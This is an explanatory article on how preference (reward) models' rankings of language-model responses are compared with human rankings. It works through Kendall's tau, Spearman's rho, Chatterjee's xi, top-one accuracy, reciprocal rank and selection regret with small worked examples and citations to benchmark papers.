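# Metrics for evaluating rankings of model responses against human preferences

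## How a model's ranking is compared with a human one

A preference model is a machine-learning model that predicts which of several responses to a prompt people will prefer. Most papers call it a reward model, because its predictions often serve as the reward when developers train a large language model. To test one, researchers give it several responses to the same prompt, sort them by its scores, and compare that order with one that people produced. The lists usually contain only three to ten responses, but there are many ways to compare two orders. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) computed nine measures on the same lists of five responses.

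The measures differ mostly in which mistakes they count and how heavily they weight them. A common measure is the share of response pairs that the model puts in the right order. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) criticizes this measure for treating every wrong pair as equally harmful. Whether this is a fault depends on what the preference model is used for.

### What a preference model does

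The usual design comes from work on training chatbots. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, took a language model, removed its final layer, and trained what remained to read a prompt and a response and output a single number. Write that number as r(x, y) for prompt x and response y. A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model turns two such scores into a prediction about people:

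P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)]

If two responses have equal scores, each has a probability of one half of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a probability of about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the model so that these probabilities fit the choices people made.

The model's prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting the scores so that responses written by their own labelers averaged zero. Training compares only responses to the same prompt and doesn't directly tie the scores on one prompt to those on another, so evaluators can't assume that a poem that scores 3 is better than a piece of tax advice that scores 1.

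Some preference models give no scores and only pick the better of two responses. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes how to choose the best of N responses with such a model by shuffling them, comparing the first two, and then comparing each winner with the next response. This takes N − 1 comparisons but doesn't produce a full ranking. To get one, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-RewardBench*, had general-purpose language models compare every possible pair and converted the results into Elo scores, as used in chess. A general-purpose model can also score responses directly. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), a language model rated summaries from 1 to 10, and the researchers used the rating as a training reward.

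Preference models have two main uses, and they draw on different parts of the ranking.

The simpler method is **best-of-N selection**. A language model generates N responses to a prompt, the preference model scores them all, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The language model does not change. N varies widely. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used 16 candidates per prompt, and Wen, Lou and colleagues used 1,280. The user sees only the top-scoring response, so it makes no difference how well the preference model ranks the others.

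The other use of a preference model is to supply the reward for training. The language model writes a response to a prompt, the preference model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues did this with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. In a newer variant, group relative policy optimisation, the language model writes several responses to each prompt and the algorithm rewards each one relative to the rest of its group, so the scores of mediocre and bad responses also affect training. Wen, Niu and colleagues built their benchmark around this point, arguing that tests of the top choice alone reduce evaluation to a "winner-take-all decision", when training depends on the order of the whole group.

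Developers also use preference models to filter training data, by generating many responses and keeping the ones that score well. This is closer to selection than to training by reward, though it may keep more than one response per prompt.

### Where human rankings come from

The most direct method is to ask a person to rank all the responses to a prompt. Ouyang and colleagues had their labelers rank between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of K responses gives K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36. They did this to collect comparisons faster, since a labeler who has already read the prompt and several responses can place one more with little extra work.

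Many datasets start from votes on pairs instead. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a user types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous language models, and votes for one. For *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) assembled 16,038 of these votes, cast by 6,120 people. A single vote orders only two responses. Ordering more takes several votes on the same prompt and a procedure for combining them, such as a sorting algorithm that decides which pair to ask about next. Wen, Lou and colleagues simulated this process with annotators who were more likely to pick the wrong response when the two were close in quality. Five responses form ten pairs, but a good sorting algorithm needs at most seven comparisons to order them. However, the comparisons it skips are the ones that might have exposed an earlier mistake.

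A third way to get a human ranking is to have a labeler grade each response, for instance on a scale of 1 to 7, and order the responses by grade. Grades also show how much better one response is than another, which an ordering does not. But coarse scales produce many ties, and people disagree about grades as they do about orderings.

Some rankings leave some pairs of responses unordered. Wen, Niu and colleagues broke each instruction into a checklist averaging about five requirements and recorded which ones each response met. They ranked one response above another only if it met every requirement that the other met and at least one more. If one response keeps to the word limit but ignores the requested format, and another does the reverse, neither ranks above the other. Annotators then reviewed the ordered pairs and removed the doubtful ones. The final lists average 7.14 responses and 10.86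 ordered pairs, less than half of the possible pairs in a list of that length.

Human labels are expensive, so researchers often use a substitute, such as another preference model. Wen, Lou and colleagues trained ten preference models on the same data, each with a different share of the labels deliberately flipped, then used each in turn as the substitute and tested the other nine against it. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports a related set-up, with eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts and two publicly available reward models as judges. Such a judge can label any number of responses and gives an exact score for each. But a high mark then means agreement with that judge, and if the judge and the model under test share a weakness, such as a bias toward long answers, the comparison will not reveal it.

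The other stand-in is a correctness check. Frick and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each prompt from tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, among other subjects. They marked each response right or wrong automatically, for example by running the code, and assumed that expert humans would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. That seems reasonable for mathematics, though it leaves out everything else people care about. Malik and colleagues pair one right response with three wrong ones for most of their prompts. They tell right from wrong using small programs for precise formatting instructions, agreement between two language models for factual accuracy, and majority votes plus a manual check for mathematics. This data ranks one response above three others but doesn't order those three, so it can test a model's first choice but not how it ranks the rest.

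Lists stay short because the number of pairs to compare grows faster than the number of responses. Four responses make 6 pairs, ten make 45, and 32 make 496. A person also has to hold all the responses in mind at once, which gets hard well before 32. Language-model judges could not easily handle 32 responses together either, so Frick and colleagues gave them a separate test made of pairs. Four responses per prompt is a common choice, used in both *RMGAP* (2026) and *RewardBench 2*. Lists longer than ten mostly depend on automatic labels.

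### From one prompt to an average

Once there is a human ranking for each prompt, the procedure is nearly always the same.

1. Take one prompt and its N responses.
2. Score each response with the preference model and sort them from highest to lowest.
3. Compare this order with the human order, using some measure that returns a single number.
4. Do the same for every prompt and average the numbers.

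In symbols, if there are P prompts, Rₚ is the model's ranking on prompt p, R*ₚ is the human ranking, and m is the measure, the final score is

M = (1/P) × [m(R₁, R*₁) + m(R₂, R*₂) + … + m(R_P, R*_P)]

Wen, Lou and colleagues calculate their rank correlations, and measures borrowed from search-engine research, separately for each prompt and then average over prompts. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy the same way. Machine translation researchers similarly compare translations of the same sentence with one another before averaging over sentences, which *Ties Matter* (2023) calls "group-by-item" correlation.

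Pooling responses to different prompts into one list and computing the measure once can give a misleading result. Suppose people rate three responses to an easy prompt 7, 6 and 5, and three responses to a hard prompt 3, 2 and 1. A preference model scores the first three 7, 8 and 9 and the second three 1, 2 and 3. It ranks the responses to each prompt in exactly the reverse order, so using it to select a response would return the worst one both times. But the six pooled responses form fifteen pairs, and the model gets the six pairs within a prompt wrong and the nine pairs across prompts right, for a score of 60%. That score comes entirely from ranking responses to the easy prompt above responses to the hard one, which doesn't help anyone choose between responses to a single prompt.

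Averaging over prompts also gives every prompt the same weight. A count of all pairs in the dataset, even one restricted to pairs within a prompt, lets prompts with long lists dominate, because a list of nine responses contains 36 pairs and a list of four contains only 6. Ouyang and colleagues ran into a version of this problem in training. Comparisons from the same labeling session are closely related, and when the researchers shuffled them all together as if they were independent, the preference model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They then treated all the comparisons from one prompt as a single unit.

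### Ranking responses and ranking models

The same papers also use these formulas for a different purpose, so it is easy to mistake one kind of result for the other.

Frick and colleagues use their Chatbot Arena votes twice. First they check how often a preference model picks the response that the voter picked. Then they use all of its picks to rank the 20 language models that wrote the responses, and compute Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations between that ranking and the one that the votes imply. A preference model can do well on the second test and poorly on the first. Suppose voters prefer language model X to language model Y in 70 of 100 contests, and the preference model prefers X in 60 of them. The preference model ranks X above Y, as the voters do, but it may have disagreed with them on anywhere from 10 to 70 of the individual contests. Many such disagreements may be acceptable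 for a leaderboard of language models, but they would be a serious problem for best-of-N selection, which depends on judging individual responses correctly.

Researchers can also compute a correlation across preference models to test whether those that do well on a benchmark also do well in use. This evaluates the benchmark rather than any one preference model. Malik and colleagues compare benchmark scores with results in best-of-16 selection for 113 preference models. Wen, Niu and colleagues run the same kind of test on 15, using a rank correlation called Somers' D.

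Wen, Lou and colleagues use both levels at once, so their tables need careful reading. For example, they compute Kendall's tau between two orders of five responses and average it over prompts to get one number per preference model. They then compute Spearman's rho between those numbers and the quality of the results that each preference model leads to. They also apply reciprocal rank, which is one divided by a rank, both to the response that a preference model chose and to the language model that they got by optimising against the most accurate preference model.

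*RMGAP* adds a comparison that doesn't use a human ranking. It rewords each prompt in three ways and checks whether the preference model ranks the same four responses consistently. This check is useful, but a model could pass it perfectly while ranking the worst response first every time.

From here on, a ranking means an order of responses to one prompt unless the text says otherwise.

### Three models and four responses

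To compare the measures, suppose people rank four responses to a prompt as A, B, C, D, from best to worst. Three preference models rank the same four responses.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human order | A | B | C | D |
| Model 1 | B | A | C | D |
| Model 2 | A | B | D | C |
| Model 3 | A | D | C | B |

Model 1 swaps the top two responses and ranks the rest correctly. Model 2 swaps only the bottom two. Model 3 ranks the best response first but reverses the order of the other three. If the models were used to select the best response, Model 1 would return B, and the other two would return A. If they were used to provide reward, Model 3 would reward D, the worst of the four, more than B or C. Which of the three is the best preference model, and is Model 1 better or worse than Model 3?

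## Rank correlation and pairwise accuracy

The usual way to compare two complete rankings is a rank correlation, which runs from −1 for exactly opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The two standard choices are Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho. Models 1 and 2 tie on both, and Model 3 scores much lower, even though Model 3 picks the best response and Model 1 doesn't.

### Kendall's tau

Tau, which the statistician Maurice Kendall introduced in 1938, is a count of pairs. Take any two responses. If the model puts them in the same order as people do, the pair is concordant, and otherwise it is discordant. Write c for the number of concordant pairs, w for the number of discordant (wrong) ones, and N for the number of responses. Then

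tau = (c − w) / [N(N − 1)/2]

The denominator is the total number of pairs, which is 6 for a list of four.

| Pair | Model 1 (B A C D) | Model 2 (A B D C) | Model 3 (A D C B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | wrong | right | right |
| A, C | right | right | right |
| A, D | right | right | right |
| B, C | right | right | wrong |
| B, D | right | right | wrong |
| C, D | right | wrong | wrong |
| tau | (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67 | (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67 | (3 − 3)/6 = 0 |

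The number of discordant pairs equals the smallest number of swaps between adjacent responses needed to turn the model's order into the human order. Models 1 and 2 need one swap each. Model 3 needs three, because B has to move up past C and D, and then C and D have to swap.

Model 3 gets every pair that contains A right and every other pair wrong. These results cancel out to a tau of 0, which is also the average for random orders, so tau alone doesn't show where the model's mistakes are.

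### Pairwise accuracy is the same measure on another scale

Models 1 and 2 get five of the six pairs right, a pairwise accuracy of 83%, and Model 3 gets three, or 50%. If there are no ties, every pair that isn't concordant is discordant, so w is the total minus c. Substituting that into the formula for tau gives

tau = 2 × (pairwise accuracy) − 1, or pairwise accuracy = (tau + 1)/2

Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, spell out this derivation for machine translation, where researchers had adopted pairwise accuracy without noting that it was a linear rescaling of Kendall's tau. An accuracy of 50% corresponds to a tau of 0, 75% to 0.5, and 90% to 0.8. The two measures therefore rank preference models in the same order.

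A paper that reports both tau and pairwise accuracy is mostly reporting one thing twice. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark for legal tasks, lists tau, rho and pairwise accuracy as three measures of agreement between rankings. Wen, Lou and colleagues also treat tau and accuracy as separate measures, and they give slightly different figures for how well each predicts the results of best-of-N selection (0.665 and 0.656). All of their lists have five responses, so without ties the two figures should match exactly. But they used tau-b, which adjusts for ties, and drew many different samples of responses, so the gap presumably comes from one of those choices and isn't evidence that tau measures something accuracy doesn't.

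The identity still holds across several prompts, but only if both measures are averaged over prompts. *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, instead pools the pairs from all its rankings and computes accuracy over the pool. Suppose a model orders all 6 pairs correctly for a prompt with four responses, and 18 of the 36 pairs for a prompt with nine. The two taus are 1 and 0, which average 0.5, and the average accuracy is 75%, as the identity requires. Pooled accuracy is 24 out of 42, or 57%, which would correspond to a tau of 0.14.

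Some papers also describe tau in a way that doesn't fit Kendall's formula, which uses all pairs. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), which predicts rewards from camera images, describes a tau of 0.5 as 75% of *consecutive* pairs being in the right order. For Model 3, counting only consecutive pairs would give −0.33 instead of 0, because the model orders only one of the three correctly (A before B, but not B before C or C before D).

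*Cheems* adds a much stricter measure, exact match, which is the share of prompts on which the model orders every pair correctly. All three example models score zero on this prompt, as would a model that reversed the whole list.

### Spearman's rho

Rho is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to ranks. It starts from how far each response has moved. Write d for the difference between a response's rank in the model's order and its rank in the human order. When there are no ties,

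rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [N(N² − 1)]

| Response | Human rank | Model 1's rank | Model 2's rank | Model 3's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Sum of d² | | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| rho | | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In Model 1's ranking, A and B have each moved one place, so the squared rank differences sum to 1 + 1 = 2 and rho is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. In Model 3's ranking, B and D have each moved two places, so the sum is 4 + 4 = 8 and rho is 1 − 48/60 = 0.2.

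Because rho squares the displacements, moving one response a long way lowers it more than moving several a little. Suppose people rank five responses A, B, C, D, E. One model ranks them B, C, D, E, A, putting the best response last but keeping the others in order. Another ranks them C, B, A, E, D. Each model gets four of the ten pairs wrong, so both have a tau of 0.2. But in the first ranking, A moved four places and the other four responses moved one place each, so the sum of squares is 16 + 4 = 20 and rho is 0. In the second, A and C moved two places each and D and E moved one, so the sum is 8 + 2 = 10 and rho is 0.5.

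Rho can also be calculated from a weighted pairwise accuracy, because a response's rank is one plus the number of responses placed above it. Each pair is weighted by the number of places that separate its two responses in the human ranking. In a list of four, the three neighbouring pairs count 1 each, A–C and B–D count 2 each, and A–D counts 3, for a total of 10. Model 3 gets B–C, C–D and B–D wrong, which is 4 out of 10, so its weighted accuracy is 60%. Doubling that and subtracting one gives its rho of 0.2, and the same calculation with equal weights gives tau.

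This means rho penalises mistakes between close neighbours a little less. In practice the two measures usually favour the same model. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, trained a small language model with six versions of a new training objective and tested how well each resulting model ranked five responses to each prompt. The best version ordered 56.7% of pairs correctly (a tau of about 0.13) and had a rho of 0.165. Rho and pairwise accuracy put the six versions in the same order except for two near-ties, in which accuracies differed by 0.02 percentage points or less.

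### The size of the mistake

Rho weights pairs by distance in rank, which is only a rough guide to distance in quality. Suppose people grade the four responses 7, 6, 4 and 1. Model 1 swaps the responses graded 7 and 6, which are one point apart, and Model 2 swaps those graded 4 and 1, which are three points apart. Tau gives the two models equal scores, and so does rho, because both use only the ranks.

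An evaluator who has grades can weight each pair by the difference between its two grades. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026), a paper on learning rewards from unreliable annotators, reports a weighted accuracy of this kind and lists as the drawback of tau that it treats all swaps equally. If the weight is the difference in grade, the six pairs in the example have a total weight of 20, and Model 1 scores 95%, Model 2 scores 85%, and Model 3 scores 50%. But the result depends on how the grades are distributed, as the same paper notes. If D's grade rose from 1 to 3, Model 2 would score the same as Model 1 without either model changing its ranking.

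Machine translation researchers have alternated between rank-based and raw-score measures for nearly two decades. According to Thompson and colleagues, the field's annual evaluation campaign used Spearman's rho until 2013, then replaced it with Pearson's correlation, which works on raw scores, partly because rho made no allowance for errors that confused only systems of nearly equal quality. Pearson's correlation proved too sensitive to a few systems of unusual quality, and in 2021 the organisers adopted pairwise accuracy, which has the same flaw as rho. Although the campaign ranked translation systems rather than responses to a prompt, the choice between ranks and raw scores involves the same trade-off in both cases.

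### Swaps at the top and at the bottom

Models 1 and 2 score the same on tau, rho and pairwise accuracy because none of these formulas depends on where in the list a mistake falls. Reversing both the human ranking and the model's ranking doesn't change which pairs agree or how far apart each response's two ranks are, so every mistake near the top of a list gets the same score as the corresponding mistake near the bottom.

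The mirror image of Model 3 ranks the responses C, B, A, D, putting the worst response last and reversing the other three. Its tau is 0 and its rho is 0.2, the same as Model 3's. But in best-of-N selection it would return C, the third-best of four, while Model 3 would return A. Tau and rho don't capture this difference in the quality of the top-ranked response, which is all that matters for best-of-N selection.

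The symmetry looks much more reasonable when the preference model supplies rewards for training. Group relative policy optimisation, in the form that Haldar and colleagues give, subtracts the group's average from each response's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. If the four scores are evenly spaced (4, 3, 2, 1), the results are about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Model 1's swap gives A 0.45 instead of 1.34 and B 1.34 instead of 0.45, so each is off by 0.89. Model 2's swap makes C and D wrong by the same amount. Model 3 gives the worst response, D, 0.45 and the second-best, B, −1.34, so training would make D more likely and B less likely. Its low tau correctly reflects this problem, however well it identifies the best response.

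Training a preference model also treats every pair equally. Ouyang and colleagues trained theirs on every pair in a ranking, and *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) names ALMoST as a later system that followed them. Their training objective contains one term for the pair A–B and one for C–D, with the same formula and weight. Pairwise accuracy on held-out rankings tests whether the model has learned what this objective trains it to do.

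Equal weights for the top and bottom are still an approximation, and the true weights can be larger at the bottom. Haldar and colleagues use a preference model to rank five responses to each prompt, then train a language model directly on the rankings. Their objective has one term that makes responses more likely and another that makes them less likely, with weights that depend on rank. The weights they chose for a list of five are as follows.

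| Human-style rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the "more likely" part | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Share of the "less likely" part | 0% | 4% | 13% | 29% | 54% |

Errors at the top of a ranking are not necessarily the most serious. If the preference model swaps the best two responses, each one's share is off by 10 percentage points in the upper row and 4 in the lower. If it swaps the worst two, each share is again off by 10 points in the upper row, but by about 26 in the lower. These figures are weights in a formula, not measured harm, and the researchers discarded rankings in which neighbouring scores were close, which should make such swaps rarer.

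### Chatterjee's xi

Wen, Lou and colleagues also tried a much newer coefficient, xi, from Chatterjee (2019), in *A new coefficient of correlation*. To compute it for a short ranking, list the responses in the human order, write down the model's rank for each, and add up the sizes of the steps from each rank to the next. Then

xi = 1 − 3 × (sum of steps) / (N² − 1)

For a list of five the denominator is 24.

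| Model's order | Its ranks for A, B, C, D, E | Sum of steps | xi | tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B C D E | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B A C D E | 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 | 5 | 0.375 | 0.8 |
| B D A E C | 3, 1, 5, 2, 4 | 11 | −0.375 | 0.2 |
| E D C B A | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4 | 0.5 | −1 |

With five responses, the perfect list and the fully reversed one both score 0.5, the highest score available. The two lists tie at any length because reversing a list changes the direction of every step but not its size. Chatterjee gives the maximum as (N − 2)/(N + 1), which is 0.4 for four responses, 0.5 for five and 0.73 for ten, and he warns readers about the effect in small samples.

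On the four-response example, xi is 0.2 for Models 1 and 2 and 0 for Model 3. A model that ranked the responses D, C, B, A would score 0.4, higher than all three, even though it would always return the worst response.

None of this is a flaw for the purpose Chatterjee designed xi to serve, which was to detect any relationship in a large sample, including one in which Y first rises with X and then falls, which tau and rho can miss. As the sample grows, xi approaches 0 if the two quantities are independent and 1 if one is an exact function of the other. It therefore approaches 1 for both a rising line and a falling line. *The exact region and an inequality between Chatterjee's and Spearman's rank correlations* (2025) proves that when xi's large-sample limit is 1, rho can be anything from −1 to 1.

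With five responses and no ties, though, the model's rank is always a function of the human rank, since each human rank occurs once. On so short a list, xi measures whether responses that are neighbours in the human order stay close together in the model's order. In the third row of the table, the model gets six of the ten pairs right but receives the lowest possible score because it scatters the neighbours. For the same reason, the score depends on which neighbours are swapped. Swapping the top two or the bottom two of five responses in an otherwise perfect order gives a score of 0.375, while swapping the second and third gives only 0.25.

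Xi can also depend on which ranking is used to sort the responses. If a model ranks four responses B, C, A, D, xi is 0 when they are sorted by the human ranking and −0.2 when they are sorted by the model's. Chatterjee made the coefficient asymmetric so that it could show whether Y depends on X without implying that X depends on Y. An evaluator comparing two rankings doesn't need that distinction, but has to state which order was used. Wen, Lou and colleagues sort by the reference ranking.

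In their experiments, xi predicted results slightly better than the other measures, but by less than the uncertainty in the estimates. This is compatible with xi giving a fully reversed ranking the same score as a perfect one. So long as a preference model mostly agrees with people, full reversals are rare and a higher xi generally does mean closer agreement. But a preference model that ranked half of its prompts perfectly and reversed the other half would have an average tau and rho of 0 and a pairwise accuracy of 50%, while its average xi on lists of five would be 0.5, the same as a perfect model's. Anyone who reports xi on short lists should also report tau or rho, at least to show whether the agreement is positive or negative.

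## Measures of the chosen response alone

Tau, rho and xi all depend on the whole ranking, but in best-of-N selection the user receives only the top-scoring response. Two preference models that rank the same response first are therefore equally good for that prompt, however differently they rank the rest.

This argument for ignoring everything ranked below first place assumes that the preference model is used only to select a response and that the candidates are fixed.

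### How far tau can mislead

Suppose the model's first choice is right. Then all N − 1 pairs that contain the best response are concordant. The remaining (N − 1)(N − 2)/2 pairs could all be discordant, as they are for Model 3, which gives the lowest possible tau:

tau = [(N − 1) − (N − 1)(N − 2)/2] / [N(N − 1)/2] = (4 − N)/N

If the first choice is wrong, at least one pair must be discordant, because some response sits above the best one. A model that only swaps the top two, as Model 1 does, has exactly one discordant pair and the highest possible tau:

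tau = 1 − 4/[N(N − 1)]

A model that ranks the worst response first gets at least N − 1 pairs wrong, so its tau can reach (N − 4)/N.

| Responses | Lowest tau with the best response first | Highest tau with the second-best first | Highest tau with the worst first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 10 | −0.6 | 0.96 | 0.6 |

With three responses, a ranking that puts the best response first never has a lower tau than one that doesn't. With four or more it can, and with ten the two ranges of tau overlap widely. A model could order 80% of the pairs among ten responses correctly (a tau of 0.6) and still choose the worst response, while another ordered only 20% correctly and chose the best.

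These are extreme cases, and tau does carry some information about the first choice. Four responses have 24 possible orders. The best response comes first in two of the three orders with a tau of 0.67, two of the five with a tau of 0.33, one of the six with a tau of 0, and none with a negative tau. But a model that always found the best response and ordered the others at random would be a perfect selector with an average tau of only 2/N, which is 0.5 for lists of four and 0.2 for lists of ten.

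### Top-one accuracy

The simplest alternative is top-one accuracy, the share of prompts on which the model's first choice is also the human first choice. In the running example, Model 1 scores 0, and Models 2 and 3 score 1. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) relates top-one accuracy to the "probability of correct selection", a term from the statistics of choosing the best of several options.

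Top-one accuracy only requires annotators to identify the best response, so it suits test sets with one good response and three bad ones, such as *RewardBench 2*. *RMGAP* has the same format but constructs its examples in an unusual way. Language models first wrote four responses to a question in different styles. For each response, a language model then wrote a version of the prompt that only this response suits. In one example, a terse and very formal definition of armed robbery is paired with a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one with a request to explain the term to teenagers at a community safety workshop. Each response is the right choice for one prompt and the wrong choice for the other three, so a preference model that ignored the prompt and always favoured the same style would be right a quarter of the time, no better than guessing.

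The best of 24 configurations scored 49.27%. It used Qwen3-235B, a large general-purpose language model, to rank all four responses at once. The strongest purpose-built preference model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored 49.16%. These figures measure agreement with people only indirectly, because language models wrote the prompts and responses, and people inspected a random fifth of the data.

A measure of the chosen response needs a rule for ties. *RMGAP* counts a prompt as correct only if the right response scores strictly higher than every rival, while Landesberg picks at random among the responses tied for first place. A judge that gave all four responses the same score would get 0% under the first rule and 25% under the second. RMGAP's rule probably explains why a small language model that rated responses one at a time scored only 20.02% on it, less than guessing would get. Random tie-breaking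 is closer to actual use, because a deployed system has to return a response even when scores are tied.

### From pairs to first choices

RMGAP also reports a pairwise accuracy, but every pair in it consists of the right response and one of its three rivals. Call this accuracy p. The right response comes first only if it wins all three of its pairs, and it loses each with probability 1 − p. If it never loses two on the same prompt, the losses fall on separate prompts and spoil a share 3(1 − p) of them. At the other extreme, it loses either all three pairs or none, and spoils only a share 1 − p. So

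1 − 3(1 − p) ≤ top-one accuracy ≤ p

If the left side is negative, the lower limit is zero. With a pairwise accuracy of 90%, top-one accuracy can be anywhere from 70% to 90%. It would be p³, or about 73%, if the three comparisons were independent.

Skywork's pairwise accuracy on RMGAP is 69.97%, which is consistent with a top-one accuracy anywhere from 10% to 70%. If the three comparisons for each prompt were independent, top-one accuracy would be 34%. It is actually 49.16%, so the errors must cluster on the same prompts. This is expected because all three comparisons use the right response's score, and a model that scores it too low will often get several of them wrong. When Skywork fails on a prompt, an average of 1.8 of the three other responses score at least as high as the right one.

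*RMGAP* presents the fall from 70% to 49% as a sign that high pairwise accuracy doesn't necessarily lead to good selection. Much of the fall is arithmetic, though, since a model that guesses also falls, from 50% to 25%. The two measures also rank the models in nearly the same order. Among the 15 configurations for which the paper's main text gives both figures, only two neighbouring pairs change places, and the pairwise accuracies within each pair differ by at most 0.2 points. In a smaller test using best-of-4 selection, *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) compares three methods of training a preference model on labels from a weaker model. Both measures ranked the three methods identically, and the best method's top-one accuracy was 2.22 points above one alternative and 1.81 above the other.

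This agreement is weaker evidence for tau than it may appear. Every pair in RMGAP contains the right response, so the benchmark leaves out the pairs that can make tau and the first choice differ.

### Reciprocal rank

Top-one accuracy gives every wrong choice the same score, whether the model chose the second-best response or the worst. Reciprocal rank gives partial credit. In the version that Wen, Lou and colleagues use, the score is one divided by the human rank of the model's chosen response. For a list of four, the possible scores are 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25, and Model 1 gets 0.5 for choosing B.

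Search-engine researchers, who invented the measure, compute it the other way round. *Best-Case Retrieval Evaluation* (Diaz, 2023) traces it to Cooper's 1968 proposal to record how far down a list of results the first relevant item appears. Kantor and Voorhees later suggested taking the reciprocal of that position, to emphasise changes near the top and to model the impatience of someone scanning for a single item. If the human favourite is the only relevant item, the measure is one divided by the rank the model gives it. Wen, Lou and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that readers might expect this version.

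The two versions can disagree about which of two models is better.

| Model's order | Human rank of the model's choice | Reciprocal | Model's rank of A | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B C D A | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.25 |
| D A B C | 4 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |

In best-of-N selection, the first model returns the second-best response and the second returns the worst, so only the version based on the human rank correctly scores the first model higher. The search-engine version suits a system that passes on a shortlist. If a person looked at each model's top two responses, they would see A in the second model's list but not in the first's. Papers usually report the average over prompts as "MRR" (mean reciprocal rank), a label used for both versions, so readers need to check which one a paper means.

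The spacing of the scores also comes from search, where it plausibly describes a searcher who loses patience while reading down a page. The score falls by 0.5 from first place to second, by 0.17 from second to third, and by 0.08 from third to fourth. Someone who receives a single response has no list to read down, and there is no general reason why the second-best response should be worth half as much as the best.

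### Selection regret and normalised selection value

If the responses have grades, an evaluator can measure the loss directly as selection regret, which is the grade of the best available response minus the grade of the chosen one. With the grades used earlier (7, 6, 4 and 1), Model 1 has a regret of 1 and the other two models have a regret of 0. Evaluators usually average regret over prompts, but some theoretical work uses the largest regret on any prompt. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* criticises using the largest regret because it considers only the worst case.

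Regret depends on the candidates as well as on the preference model. When the responses are nearly equal in quality, even a bad model has a small regret. Normalised selection value adjusts for this by comparing the model's gain over a random pick with the largest gain available:

normalised selection value = (quality of chosen − average quality) / (quality of best − average quality)

The averages are over the N responses to the prompt. A score of 1 means the model chose the best response, 0 means it did as well as a random pick would on average, and a negative score means it did worse. Wen, Lou and colleagues call the measure Bo5 because their lists have five responses.

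It distinguishes cases that any rank-based measure scores the same. For example, a model might choose B, the second-best response, on two different prompts.

| Qualities of A, B, C, D | Average | Regret | Normalised selection value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 8, 4, 3 | 6 | 1 | (8 − 6)/(9 − 6) = 0.67 |
| 9, 4, 3.5, 3.5 | 5 | 5 | (4 − 5)/(9 − 5) = −0.25 |

Top-one accuracy is 0 and reciprocal rank is 0.5 on both prompts. On the first prompt, the user gets most of the available benefit. On the second, the system would have done better on average by choosing at random, because only A would have given the user much benefit.

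The score can fall far below zero. If the qualities are 9, 9, 9 and 1, choosing the last response scores −3, enough to cancel three perfect choices elsewhere. If they are 9, 1, 1 and 1, choosing a bad response scores only −0.33. The score is undefined when all the responses are equally good.

The result also depends on how the evaluator averages over prompts. Wen, Lou and colleagues compute the ratio for each prompt and then average the ratios. Landesberg averages the qualities over all prompts and then takes a single ratio, which he calls the recovery rate. Suppose one prompt has responses with qualities 9, 5, 5 and 5, and another has responses with qualities 5.1, 5, 5 and 5. One model picks the best response only on the first prompt, and another picks it only on the second. The average of the ratios is 33% for both models. The recovery rate is 97% for the first model and −30% for the second,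 because nearly all of the possible gain was on the first prompt. The recovery rate is the better choice for judging a system's total benefit to its users.

Landesberg used recovery rate to test GPT-5 as a judge. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100, and he compared its choices with the dataset's reference quality scores. It chose the best response on 31.6% of prompts, against 25% for guessing, and its recovery rate was 21.0%. If every wrong choice were equally bad, a top-one accuracy of 31.6% would imply a recovery rate of about 9%. GPT-5's rate was higher either because its wrong choices were often decent responses or because it found the best response more often when the responses differed more in quality.

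The study also shows that a pooled correlation can be misleading in real data. GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores across all prompts, but at only 0.27 within prompts (where the average tau was 0.26). Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The four candidates came from different models and system prompts, whereas a deployed system usually draws all its candidates from one model, so the exact figures may not apply there.

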